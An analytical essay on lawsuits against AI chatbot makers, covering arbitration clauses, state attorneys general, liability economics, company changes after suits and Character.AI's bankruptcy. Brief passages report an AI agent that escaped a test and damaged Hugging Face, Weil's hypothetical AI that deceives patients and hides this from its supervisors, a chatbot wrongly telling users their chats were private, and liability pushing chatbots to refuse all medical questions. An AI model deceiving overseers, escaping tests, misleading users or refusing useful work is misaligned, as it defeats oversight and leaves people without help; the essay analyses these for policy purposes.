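Companies also choose the forum, before any dispute exists, by putting an arbitration clause in their terms of service. The clause sends a user's claims to a private arbitrator instead of a court. OpenAI's terms for American users have contained one since 2023, and new users have 30 days to opt out. Such clauses usually forbid class actions too, and in 2011 the US Supreme Court enforced that kind of ban over California's objection. A subscriber who has lost $80 will rarely arbitrate alone, and a decision in that subscriber's favor would not be binding in other cases.

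Arbitration clauses do not bind everyone who might sue. The Supreme Court held in 2002 that a worker's arbitration agreement did not bind a federal agency because the agency had never signed it, and the same reasoning protects an attorney general. Nippon and the victims at Tumbler Ridge also never agreed to OpenAI's terms for their claims. One odd result is that an adult who follows dangerous advice from ChatGPT may have to arbitrate, while a stranger whom that adult injures can go before a jury.

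Children can usually cancel contracts they have signed, but their families may have to fight the company to do so. A Texas mother told a US Senate hearing in September 2025 that Character Technologies had forced her case into arbitration under terms that her son supposedly accepted at 15 and that capped the company's liability at $100. California is less favorable to companies because its Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that a contract clause cannot take away a consumer's right to seek an injunction protecting the general public. That ruling preserves part of a typical claim under the state's Unfair Competition Law (UCL).

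An arbitration clause can also be expensive for the company that wrote it. In 2020 a federal judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate individually with 5,010 couriers, as its own terms required. The filing fees alone came to about $9.5 million, at $1,900 per courier. Lawyers could also file wiretap claims as large numbers of individual arbitrations, since damages of $5,000 a call make even a single claim worth filing.

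### Which attorneys general sue, and whom

At least 12 states had sued OpenAI by early December 2026. Nine have Republican attorneys general: Florida, Texas, and seven of the eight states that sued in October. The Democrats are Arizona's Kris Mayes, who was part of the October group, California's Rob Bonta and Oregon's Dan Rayfield. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a repost from the newsletter Platformer, remarked on the "notable partisan cast" of the October suits and contrasted them with the suits 42 attorneys general brought against Meta in 2023.

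The partisan pattern is weaker than it looks from the nine-to-three split. Republicans hold somewhat more than half of these offices, and one coordinated group filed eight of the 12 suits, so those eight were not independent decisions. Democrats filed both of the November suits. The alleged harms don't divide neatly by party either. Oregon's complaint about children resembles Iowa's, and both California and Iowa object to how OpenAI tests its agents.

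Most attorneys general are elected, and elections may affect when they sue. Suing a famous company on behalf of children is good publicity, and six of the eight states that sued on October 14 were due to elect an attorney general 20 days later. But Montana and West Virginia had no such election in 2026, and California sued after its election. Attorneys general can also use a lawsuit to seek what a failed bill would have required. Florida's attempts to pass AI legislation stalled, and *Florida is now OpenAI's biggest problem in red America* says Attorney General Uthmeier's suit parallels them by seeking to make OpenAI obtain parental consent.

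Attorneys general have pursued far fewer companies than they have warned. In August 2025, they sent letters about sexual conversations with children to 13 companies, including Google, Apple, Microsoft, Anthropic and the maker of Replika, according to MLex's *More than 40 US state AGs demand companies end predatory AI interactions* (2025). States have since taken legal action against at least three of the 13 over their chatbots. Kentucky's Republican attorney general, Russell Coleman, brought what Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) calls the first such case, against Character Technologies. OpenAI later faced state legal action too. On November 23, 2026, Oregon and Virginia took action against the operators of X and its chatbot Grok, accusing them of promoting both as safe while failing to block child exploitation, according to the Oregon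 Department of Justice's *All Oregon DOJ News*.

Companies that no state has sued have had similar problems. In the closest comparison, characters on Replika and four other services also gave out invalid Pennsylvania medical licence numbers, but Pennsylvania's suit names only Character Technologies. Edelson says that users have discussed and planned mass-casualty attacks using Google's Gemini as well as ChatGPT. On the day that eight states sued only OpenAI, the FTC reportedly asked both OpenAI and Anthropic about security incidents.

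Attorneys general sometimes admit that they are singling out a company. When 35 of them wrote to xAI about sexual images made without consent, they acknowledged similar problems on other platforms but said Grok "merits special attention", according to Kelley Drye's *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*. The reason they gave, that xAI had promoted such images and made them easy to produce, relates to danger.

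These comparisons are rough because there is no common count of incidents and companies disclose them to different degrees. A company that reports its failures candidly also gives prosecutors more to use. Size matters too. If two chatbots each cause one serious injury a year for every 10 million users, the one with a billion users will cause 100 injuries a year and the one with 20 million will cause two. A state can therefore have a safety reason to sue the larger company first, even though the smaller company's product is no safer for the person using it.

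The choice of plaintiff and court changes how much a company can owe and what a judge can order. It is too early to conclude that this choice matters more than how dangerous the chatbot is, because no state's case over a chatbot has reached a reported verdict, and the company sued most often also has the most widely used chatbot.

### Experiments, shared complaints and appeals

Attorneys general defend states' freedom to adopt different rules. In November 2025 a bipartisan group of 36 told Congress that states must be able to use existing laws and develop new approaches, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). Other states can copy Montana's limit on features that prolong a minor's use if it works, or avoid it if it makes chatbots useless for homework.

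However, an experiment needs a comparison group. OpenAI can require age checks in one state and not another, so researchers could measure the difference. But it is unlikely to train a separate model for Montana, so a change in how ChatGPT talks would probably reach every state at once.

Because the states coordinate, their demands are more alike than the statutes they sue under. The October complaints share lawyers and long passages, so OpenAI can often answer several states with one change. In November 2026, a bipartisan group of 42 attorneys general challenged a plan to auction Character.AI's private chats from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). Acting together was easier because the company was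 bankrupt and a single court controlled the sale. The type of plaintiff still matters in bankruptcy, which automatically halts most private lawsuits but generally lets governments keep enforcing consumer and licensing laws, though not collect money judgments.

Appeals can settle disagreements between judges over what a statute means, but they can't remove differences between states' statutes. California's Supreme Court could choose between the two wiretap tests, and every court applying CIPA would have to follow it. No court can reconcile Oregon's way of counting violations with Iowa's, because each state's highest court has final authority over what that state's laws mean. The US Supreme Court can set a single nationwide rule only on federal questions, such as whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's words.

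Consolidation has a similar limit. California has put many of the private suits against OpenAI before one judge, but no procedure combines cases pending in different states' courts. Federal courts have such a procedure for their own cases. If OpenAI had kept Florida's suit in federal court and moved the October suits there too, it could have asked a panel of federal judges to send all nine to a single judge for everything before trial.

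## What it would take for these suits to reward safer systems

A company that cares only about money will make its chatbot safer if the change costs less than it saves in expected legal payments. Economists consider the change worthwhile for society if it costs less than the amount by which it reduces expected harm, which is the probability of an injury times the damage it does. The two tests give the same result when the chance that a court holds the company liable for an injury, multiplied by the award, equals the damage from that injury.

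### Under-deterrence, over-deterrence and the multiplier

The economist Steven Shavell formalized this in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). Society wants to minimize x + p(x)h, where x is what the company spends on care, p(x) is the resulting probability of an accident, and h is the harm an accident would do. The company instead minimizes x + p(x) × q × min(h, y), where q is the chance that someone sues and y is the company's assets. The two expressions match only if victims always sue and the company can always pay. If half the victims never sue, or a start-up with $2 million in assets causes $20 million of harm, the company will spend too little on care.

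Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot's medical advice seriously injures ten people a year, each injury does $1 million of harm, and one injury in five leads to an award. The company could pay $3 million a year for a second system to check its medical answers, which would prevent half the injuries. It could also refuse all medical questions, which would prevent every injury but cost $12 million in lost subscriptions. For now, assume that this sum also covers everything users lose.

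| Yearly cost | Do nothing | Check the answers | Refuse all medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| To society | $10 million | $8 million | $12 million |
| To the company, if awards are $1 million | $2 million | $4 million | $12 million |
| To the company, if awards are $5 million | $10 million | $8 million | $12 million |
| To the company, if awards are $20 million | $40 million | $23 million | $12 million |

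Checking the answers is best for society. But if each award equals the harm, the company does nothing, because it expects to pay for only two injuries out of ten. If awards are $20 million, it refuses every medical question, including the ones it would have answered well. It checks the answers when awards are $5 million, because awards of five times the harm offset the one-in-five chance of liability.

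Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, use this reasoning to argue that courts should ordinarily award extra damages if and only if the defendant had a significant chance of escaping liability. Courts instead look at how reprehensible the conduct was and how rich the defendant is. Calandrillo (2010), in *Penalizing Punitive Damages*, agrees that this is a mistake. He would award extra damages against any company that might have escaped liability, even if it had done nothing outrageous. He would refuse them otherwise, because excessive awards raise prices and lead people to buy too little of a useful product.

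By this standard, the $10.3 million Nippon wants from OpenAI, about 34 times its alleged loss, would be right only if courts made OpenAI pay for roughly one such loss in 34. That rate isn't absurd, since Nippon's opponents in other lawsuits may well be using ChatGPT without anyone noticing, but nobody has tried to estimate the actual rate.

The multiplier is only a first approximation. *Deterrence and Damages* (Craswell 1999) shows that the best penalty is lower than the formula suggests under some ways of setting penalties, and can be higher or lower under others. One complication is that care can reduce the chance of liability as well as the chance of an accident. A company that checks its answers has a better defence if one of them injures somebody, so it has a reason to check them even without the multiplier.

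### Four tests of a coherent incentive

A law can push a company toward a safer product only if the safer product lowers what the company expects to pay. That requires four things:

- The trigger tracks the danger. If liability depends on something other than the product's dangerous behaviour, changing that behaviour saves the company nothing.
- A safer design reduces liability, and a mere notice does not. A company that can escape liability with a $10,000 disclaimer won't spend $3 million on checking answers. A warning that actually prevents injuries, like the one International Harvester should have given farmers, counts as a safety measure.
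- The payment tracks the harm, after allowing for the injuries that never reach a court.
- The company can predict the rule while it is still designing the product. Otherwise it can't fill in the table above.

The next table applies these tests to the five families of statute.

| Family | Does the trigger track the danger? | Does a safer design reduce liability? | Does the payment track the harm? | Can the company predict the rule? |
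|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing laws | Partly: a false licence invites misplaced trust, but correct advice can also be unlicensed practice | Partly: a model can learn not to claim a licence, but better advice is no defence | No: the usual remedy is an injunction, whether or not anyone was hurt | Yes for false licences; no for "practising", which old cases define very broadly |
| Wiretap laws (CIPA) | Only for privacy: bad advice given with everyone's consent to the recording is lawful | Partly: deleting recordings helps, but valid consent is enough | No: the sum per violation is the same for a pizza order and a medical confession | No: judges disagree about whether unused capability counts |
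| Consumer-protection statutes | Yes for unfairness; for deception, only if the false claim concerns a real danger | Yes for unfairness where users can't protect themselves; for deception, lowering the claim also works | Partly: judges can adjust penalties, but states count violations differently | Partly: a company knows if a specific claim is false, but "unfair" is vague |
| California's UCL | It depends on the law the plaintiff borrows | It depends on the borrowed law, though an injunction can require a new design | No: private plaintiffs recover only money they lost to the company, even after a death | No: any statute might supply the rule, and courts use several tests of unfairness |
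| Recovery statutes | Yes: the government must show wrongdoing and a product that can cause harm | Partly: a safer design can avoid the breach, but market share ignores differences among companies in breach | Mostly: the sum is actual public spending, which leaves out victims' own losses | No: none yet covers AI, and a legislature can apply a new one to past events |

No family of laws passes all four tests. Unfairness claims come closest among the laws states now use, because the court has to compare injuries with benefits, much as in the first row of the numerical example. Their weakness is the payment, because a judge who correctly identifies the fault in a chatbot can still set the penalty by counting web-page visits.

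CIPA's fixed sum is easier to defend than the table suggests, but only when few recordings lead to an award. People rarely discover that a vendor has secretly recorded them. If a recording did $5 of harm and one in a thousand led to an award, $5,000 would be the correct amount. But a class action covers thousands of callers at once, including those who would never have found out. If a court awards damages for every recorded call, the correct amount would be $5 per call, and $5,000 would be a thousand times too high.

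Licensing suits could spread quickly without doing much for safety. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) points out that regulators in virtually every state could bring a case like Pennsylvania's, but even fifty such cases would give companies no reason to improve the advice their systems give.

### Complying without becoming safer

Changing the model is often the most expensive way to reduce liability. Under a wiretap law, a company can more cheaply add a consent box that users click without reading. Loring and colleagues describe courts as increasingly sceptical of such boxes unless they disclose the vendor and its use of the data.

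To get valid consent, a company must therefore tell people something useful. Their consent also removes the wrong CIPA addresses, because listening to someone who has knowingly agreed is not eavesdropping. A consent box should disappoint only people who expected a privacy law to make chatbots safer in other ways.

Companies can take a similar shortcut under deception law by promising less. The best counterargument is that penalties for false promises make true ones more valuable. Without penalties, a company that tested its model on 10,000 conversations with teenagers and a company that tested nothing could advertise the same protections, and a school could not tell them apart. Penalties mean that only the careful company can safely make a specific claim.

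This works for claims that a court can check, such as an error rate, but not for pledges about future research.

Refusing useful questions is a harder problem, because the people who lose the answers can't sue. In the invented example, suppose instead that refusing all medical questions costs the company only $4 million in subscriptions, while users lose another $8 million worth of help. At the correct award of $5 million, checking the answers still costs the company $8 million a year, so it refuses. Society is worse off even though the court set the right award. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026), a paper on AI legal advice, also warns that relying on liability alone can produce excessive caution when a technology is new and its risks are uncertain.

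Making liability depend on fault would discourage refusals more than the risk of losing users to a chatbot that answers them, which helps little if every company faces the same suits. If a company that checks its answers has done all the law requires, it owes nothing for the five injuries that remain, and its total cost falls from $8 million to $3 million. Checking is then cheaper than refusing, so the company checks. A properly applied unfairness test can work this way because it includes what users gain, but a ban on unlicensed practice cannot.

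The most worrying perverse effect is that a cautious lawyer might see these suits as a reason for a company to look for fewer problems, write less down and publish less. Kyla Lee emphasizes that British Columbia's case rests on what OpenAI allegedly knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. If OpenAI's systems had never flagged the account, the province would have had a much weaker case. Plaintiffs in other chatbot suits also plead that developers knew of a danger and concealed it, according to Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire*. Florida has built much of its motion against OpenAI on incidents that became public, some of them through OpenAI itself.

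Several things weaken a company's incentive to avoid learning about harms. A court can hold a company responsible for what it should have known, as under Arizona's penalty provision. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, although a company can report only what it detects. Companies also need monitoring to catch fraud and hacking, regardless of how courts rule. Wilful ignorance is also risky, because discovery could give the other side an email explaining why the company stopped monitoring, which would be strong evidence against it.

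Strict liability is the more complete solution. Under it, a company pays for the harm its product causes whether or not it was careless, so it saves money by monitoring the product to prevent injuries and gains nothing by staying ignorant of them. But the company must also pay for injuries that happen even after it has checked its product's answers, which again gives it a reason to have the product refuse to answer. A legislature that wants both monitoring and useful answers might keep a fault-based rule and separately require companies to monitor, with some protection for those that report what they find.

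### Disasters with no plaintiff in advance

Suppose a model under development has a 1% chance of helping someone build a biological weapon. Nobody can yet identify the victims, and a private plaintiff usually needs an injury, or a threatened one that is more than speculative, to sue. An attorney general can act earlier, as Florida is trying to do, but has to connect the danger to a trade practice or a nuisance. Suing after the harm does not solve the problem, because no AI company could pay for the damage from an epidemic.

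Economists call a defendant in this position judgment-proof. The problem also arises with harms well short of a catastrophe. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* notes that many AI legal services come from young companies with little money, and Character Technologies has already filed for bankruptcy with lawsuits pending. But the problem is most severe where the possible harm is largest, because a company with $50 billion in assets can lose no more than that, whether a disaster does $100 billion or $1 trillion in damage.

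To get around this, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) that courts should charge companies for catastrophic risk when a smaller accident reveals it. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial, recruits patients by deception and coercion, and hides this from the people and software supervising it. A hundred patients each suffer $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million. The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each patient would receive $20 million in punitive damages.

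The attack on Hugging Face in July looks like the kind of near miss Weil has in mind, since an agent escaped a test and did limited damage but could have done more. Under his proposal, a claim over Hugging Face's modest losses could force OpenAI to pay punitive damages for the larger risk. Current law makes this unlikely. Weil acknowledges that punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness and that courts resist high multiples of the actual loss, and his example uses a multiple of 200. He thinks state courts or legislatures could change these rules.

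A jury would also have to decide whether the chance of catastrophe was 0.2% or 0.02%, which would change the damages from $2 billion to $200 million. Weil replies that a regulator has to make the same kind of estimate before any accident has provided evidence. The point about timing is fair, but a regulator can spend two years on the estimate with a permanent staff and revise it without reopening a court judgment.

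The proposal fails if no near miss precedes the catastrophe. It could also encourage companies to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without reducing the large risk. Weil concedes this and would limit the extra damages to cases where the best precautions against the small harm would also reduce the large one. In the drug trial, a company that merely made its system better at recruiting willing patients would have removed the warning without fixing the deception.

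Even with Weil's reform, liability would not cover some dangers. In *The limits of liability* (2024), he gives the example of a laboratory that publishes details of its model and so helps its rivals catch up. The leading company then hurries, takes less care and releases something harmful. No court would hold the first laboratory responsible. He also doubts that anyone could recover damages for AI-generated misinformation in an election. Lawsuits after the fact also do little to deter government officials, because the state is often immune and, when it isn't, someone else pays.

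Compulsory insurance would deal with part of the problem by making a company pay before anything goes wrong. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that premiums spread the expected loss over time, even though the company has no more assets at risk than before. The paper cites evidence from environmental law that companies unable to pay for their damage take less care, and that insurance mandates can help. A mandate is necessary because a company has little reason to insure against losses it would never have to pay. None of the five families of statute contains an insurance mandate for AI developers. At Harvard (2026) in February, Weil was still recommending insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities.

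### Scholars on regulation through litigation

The dispute over whether governments should regulate an industry by suing it goes back to the tobacco cases. *Regulation through Litigation* (Viscusi, 2002) presents the main objection, which is that governments use lawsuits as financial leverage to make companies accept policies with less public input and accountability than ordinary regulation.

The 1998 settlement with 46 states shows what he means. *Tobacco Regulation through Litigation* (Viscusi and Hersch, 2010) describes it as an excise tax that no legislature passed. A small group of attorneys general negotiated it in secret with the companies, along with sweeping restrictions that were not at issue in the lawsuits. Payments depended on future sales rather than on past wrongdoing. A company that entered the market later, and so had never deceived anyone, had to pay at the same rate, as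 would the maker of a completely safe cigarette.

Such a payment fails the tests above badly, because it gives a company a reason to sell fewer cigarettes but not to make safer ones. The AI equivalent would be a settlement that charged every company a dollar per user, whatever its chatbot did.

Engstrom and Rabin (2021), in *Pursuing Public Health Through Litigation*, judge the tobacco litigation more favourably because they look at its later effects. Cigarette companies raised prices by more than $1.10 a pack between 1998 and 2000, and smoking fell. The suits also produced evidence that regulators had lacked, including how companies had manipulated nicotine and marketed to children. Minnesota's case alone uncovered about 35 million pages of undisclosed documents. Philip Morris fell from the second most admired corporation in America in a 1990 survey to the worst reputation in the country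 in a different survey by 1999. In 2009 Congress let the Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco.

Engstrom and Rabin call litigation a catalyst in cases like this, but they are cautious about causation and admit that it does not always work that way. Suits against gun makers, for example, provoked legislatures into protecting the industry. They also list tort law's faults as a regulator: it is backward-looking, slow, blunt, unpredictable and undemocratic.

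Their comparison between tobacco and opioids is especially useful for AI. Smoking has so little social value that almost any reduction is good, so even an untargeted tax on cigarettes can improve public health. Opioids relieve severe pain, and an untargeted cut in supply hurts patients who need them or sends users to more dangerous street drugs. Chatbots are more like opioids, because a settlement that merely reduced their use could leave people without advice or send them to a less safe chatbot. The tobacco settlement is therefore a poor model for AI, even if it was right for tobacco.

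Writers on AI disagree about how much to rely on liability. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls tort liability America's default way of governing frontier AI and notes that the rules vary considerably from state to state. Weil wants to build on that default. He argues that companies know more about their models than regulators do, and that strict liability gives companies a reason to look for new precautions, while negligence requires only established ones. He is responding to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who would use tort law mainly to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) expresses doubt that judges and state legislators have the tools to make liability consistent, enforceable or fair.

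Some scholars have long doubted that companies respond to liability as the models assume. Schwartz, a tort scholar, observes that much of modern tort law would be justifiable if it deterred dangerous conduct, but that the realists among his colleagues question whether it does. For example, an engineer who has never heard of CIPA won't design a product to avoid liability under it.

Frazier (2025), writing in the legal publication Lawfare, favours having attorneys general enforce existing consumer-protection law against AI companies. The business-law scholar Matthew Gaske goes further and treats their partisanship as an asset. According to the abstract reproduced in Public Citizen's *Paper on State AGs and Federalist Technology Regulation*, he thinks they can offer a president useful lawsuits and political visibility, and that the president can in return press their demands on an industry that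 wants federal contracts. But an attorney general who trades enforcement for influence may go easy on a dangerous product for reasons unrelated to the danger.

Berin Szóka, the president of TechFreedom, objects that inconsistent state consumer-protection laws would stifle AI services. In *States Shouldn't Diverge from Modern FTC Case Law, Especially on AI*, he accepts that these laws should apply to AI as they do to any other technology, but he wants states to take a unified approach. A unified approach would help companies predict what the law requires, but it would also remove Montana's looser test of unfairness and the chance to find out whether that test works better.

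*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) suggests that liability and regulation work better together than either does alone, at least for ordinary risks. It compares them on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the company can pay for the harm, whether it is likely to be sued, and what each system costs to run. AI companies know more about their own models than regulators do, which favours liability. Regulation is favoured when the harm is so large that the company may be unable to pay, or so hard to trace that it may never be sued.

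In the 1983 model, a regulator who can't tell dangerous companies from safer ones has to set one standard for all of them. Liability gives the more dangerous companies a reason to do more than the standard requires, so the regulator can set it lower and burden the safer ones less. This supports the approach of the three bills before Congress, which would create a regulator and leave stronger state laws in place. But liability no longer has this advantage if companies are unlikely to be sued or can pay for only a small part of the harm. The model therefore implies relying on regulation to prevent a catastrophe that would bankrupt any developer.

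## What companies changed after being sued

Companies have changed their chatbots repeatedly since families and states began suing them, as Shavell's model would predict. But news coverage, new laws and federal inquiries arrived in the same months as the lawsuits, and companies had already planned some of the changes. A change that follows a suit by a few weeks is therefore weak evidence that the suit caused it. Much stronger evidence would be a court order requiring the change, an internal document giving the suit as the reason, or a similar company that nobody sued and made no changes.

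The table lists the main changes at Character Technologies and OpenAI.

| Date | Change | Legal pressure beforehand | Other likely causes | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Character.AI gives minors a separate model | *Garcia*, October 2024 | Press coverage | The model |
| September 2025 | ChatGPT gets parental controls | *Raine*, August 2025 | FTC inquiry; OpenAI's restructuring | Access and settings |
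| October 2025 | OpenAI retrains ChatGPT for conversations about suicide and delusions | *Raine* | Press coverage; work already under way | The model |
| October 2025 | OpenAI rewrites its rule on legal and medical advice | No suit directly on point | Merging of older policies | Wording |
| November 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chat for minors | Several families' suits | SB 243; a bill in Congress; FTC inquiry | Access |
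| February 2026 | OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o from ChatGPT | *Raine* and later suits | Routine replacement, first tried before *Raine* | The model |
| February 2026 | OpenAI loosens its criteria for alerting police | None yet from the Tumbler Ridge families in California | The shooting; Canadian ministers | Staff procedures |
| August 2026 | ChatGPT for Teens | Florida's suit and a 42-state subpoena, June 2026 | SB 1119, then before California's legislature | Access and content for teenagers |

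### Character.AI and minors

Two months after Megan Garcia sued, Character Technologies moved users under 18 to a separate model with more conservative answers, particularly in romantic conversations. On October 29, 2025, it announced that minors would lose open-ended chat, the service's main feature, within four weeks, though they could still make videos and stories with the characters. The second change restricted access without altering the model. It works only if the company can tell who is a minor, so the company introduced age-estimation software.

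Several more families had sued by then, and the company was also under pressure from government. The FTC had demanded information from it in September, Governor Newsom had signed SB 243 on October 13, and the day before the announcement, two senators had introduced a bill to ban companion chatbots for minors. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators, but that is weak evidence about whether the lawsuits influenced its decision, since a defendant has good reason not to credit the people suing it.

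The suits are a better explanation than SB 243 alone for the company's decision to exclude minors, because the law requires break reminders for minors but doesn't require companies to exclude them. Minors hold only about a tenth of the company's American accounts, and a wrongful-death claim could have arisen over any of them.

In October 2026, a group of 40 attorneys general still called the restriction incomplete and possible to circumvent, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They were the company's adversaries, and they were giving their assessment, not the results of a published test.

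### Parental controls and a new model for ChatGPT

On August 26, 2025, the day the Raines sued, OpenAI announced that it would add parental controls, and it launched them on September 29. Because the announcement came the same day, the suit is very unlikely to have given OpenAI the idea, but it could easily have affected the timing. The controls let a parent link to a teenager's account, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, switch off features such as voice, and receive an alert if the system detects acute distress.

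OpenAI also needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to block its planned corporate restructuring, which gave both offices leverage without a lawsuit. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, spoke with Sam Altman that September and said he was "encouraged" by the company's response, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). Despite the changes, Bonta sued OpenAI 14 months later.

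Meta also announced parental controls for its AI characters in October 2025, two months after Reuters reported that the company's internal rules had allowed chatbots to hold "sensual" conversations with children. The news story was the obvious trigger, so this partial comparison suggests that OpenAI might have added controls without *Raine*, though perhaps more slowly.

The controls were easy to avoid at first. A Washington Post columnist got around them in about five minutes by logging out and opening a new account. OpenAI partly addressed this in January 2026, when it began estimating users' ages from their behaviour. ChatGPT for Teens followed in August, and its one outside check has been a critical report that Common Sense Media published in October.

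The change closest to the Raines' complaint was to the model itself. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had retrained ChatGPT's default model with advice from more than 170 mental-health experts. In its own tests on difficult conversations about self-harm, acceptable answers rose from 77% to 91%. Such figures call for caution, because an independent comparison from earlier that month found that a newer model did worse. The Center for Countering Digital Hate sent 120 prompts on subjects such as suicide and eating disorders to GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5. GPT-5 gave harmful answers 53% of the time, against 43% for GPT-4o. The group ran its tests before the October update and through OpenAI's developer interface, which lacks some of ChatGPT's safeguards.

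OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine used, from ChatGPT in February 2026. It had first removed the model on August 7, 2025, almost three weeks before the Raines sued, but restored it because users protested. The lawsuits may have strengthened the case for removing it again, though OpenAI said hardly anyone was still choosing it.

### Alerts to police and advice from professionals

In August 2025 OpenAI said it would consider telling the police when human reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to someone else. It loosened its criteria for contacting the police within weeks of the Tumbler Ridge shooting, before the families sued in California. Public anger and the prospect of legislation in Ottawa are the most likely causes, although any company in that position would also have expected lawsuits.

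OpenAI changed only what its staff do with a flagged conversation, not the model or access to it. Outsiders therefore cannot test the new rules by talking to ChatGPT. They would need to know how many users OpenAI reports and how many of those reports lead the police to a real threat.

The October 2025 rule on professional advice changed even less. OpenAI's revised usage policy forbids tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Some news outlets reported that ChatGPT would stop answering medical questions, but OpenAI's head of health AI, Karan Singhal, replied that the model's behaviour had not changed. An earlier version of the policy already had a similar rule for developers who build products on OpenAI's models, and the new version merged the company's separate policies into one. Nippon did not sue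 until five months later, so its suit cannot have caused the new wording.

### Vendors that record calls and meetings

The wiretap suits have left much less public evidence of changes. No vendor sued over calls or meetings appears to have announced that it changed its consent notices, or its training on customers' conversations, in response to a suit. Some may have made changes without announcing them. A vendor such as ConverseNow deals with restaurants under private contracts, and the restaurant often controls what a caller hears before the AI agent starts talking.

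The later complaints give some indirect evidence about whether companies changed. Plaintiffs sued Otter in August 2025, and any competitor could see the risk. Yet nearly a year later, according to the woman suing Granola, the company still left its notices to other participants off by default. The recording notice that the Chipotle caller heard isn't evidence of change either, because businesses played such notices long before they used AI.

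Five of Character.AI's competitors in companion chatbots also did not copy its changes, and were still giving out false licence numbers a month after Pennsylvania sued it.

### The bankruptcy of Character Technologies

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company had debts of more than $50 million and blamed high development costs. *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) puts its losses at $8 million to $9 million a month. Lawsuits and investigations added to its costs and must have put off investors, but with losses this large, it could have failed without them.

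Two days after the filing, the 40 attorneys general warned the court that the company had restricted minors voluntarily and that a buyer could reverse the restrictions. They were right about the law, because although Kentucky and Pennsylvania had sued, neither had obtained a final order requiring the company to keep minors out. A new owner short of revenue could readmit them, subject to state chatbot laws.

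Character.AI's bankruptcy sale also raised concerns about users' conversations. The Bankruptcy Code restricts the sale of personal information only if the privacy policy in force on the filing date forbids the transfer. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) recounts that the US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, asked for an independent privacy ombudsman. The Trustee noted that the company had updated its policy in July while "actively seeking to sell its assets". An August 2025 version had already allowed some disclosure in a sale. But when users asked the chatbot whether their conversations were private, it told them that nothing was shared without their explicit permission. The judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one.

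The states also proposed nine conditions for any buyer of the platform and its data. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the standard contract the company filed in November contained none of them. Under that contract, an attorney general's investigation would not count as the kind of serious problem that might let a buyer withdraw.

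Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, which belongs to a New York venture fund and had existed for less than three weeks, won the December auction. It bid $24.7 million in cash, or more than $32 million with other consideration. Disney separately agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the buyer will receive adults' chat histories so that the service can continue, but not the accounts or data of users under 18. The court was due to consider both deals on December 7 and 8.

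The company probably excluded minors partly because the attorneys general had challenged the auction of users' chats. The exclusion covers only users the company knows to be minors, so the chats of a 15-year-old who claimed to be 20 could still be sold. The company has not announced that it will delete the data it excluded from the sale.

The two deals would bring in about $45 million in cash, which is less than the company owes even before the cost of the bankruptcy. An injured user or a state seeking penalties would have to compete with the company's other creditors for that money. According to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company also asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims. The new owner would therefore generally not have to pay for harm from before the sale, but it would still be liable for what its characters do afterwards.

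Free-and-clear sales raise more money for injured users to share, because bidders who might inherit unknown lawsuits would offer less. An earlier deal did the damage to deterrence. In August 2024, two months before Garcia sued, Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology, hire its founders and buy out early investors. Garcia's suit also named the founders and Google, but most of the money made from Character.AI had left the company before any court could order it to pay.

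Later investors did worse, since a company once valued at more than $1 billion is now being sold for a small fraction of that. Investors in similar start-ups will notice, but they will find it harder to decide whether the lesson is to protect teenagers or to spend less on computing.

### What the states got from Meta

States have sued Meta under consumer-protection laws over the design of Facebook and Instagram and its effects on children. No state's chatbot case has produced a result comparable to those against Meta. The $18 billion settlement and $942 million award that news reports often mention come from separate cases.

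The $942 million comes from New Mexico's child-safety suit against Meta in state court. It combines the jury's $375 million penalty from March 2026 with the $567 million that Judge Bryan Biedscheid added in August, according to the Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026). The total includes $420 million for treating young people. The judge also ordered Meta to improve age verification, reduce addictive features, limit the hours that users under 17 spend on its platforms, and restrict how its chatbots interact with children. The chatbot restriction makes the order an unusually close precedent for the OpenAI suits. Meta said it would appeal.

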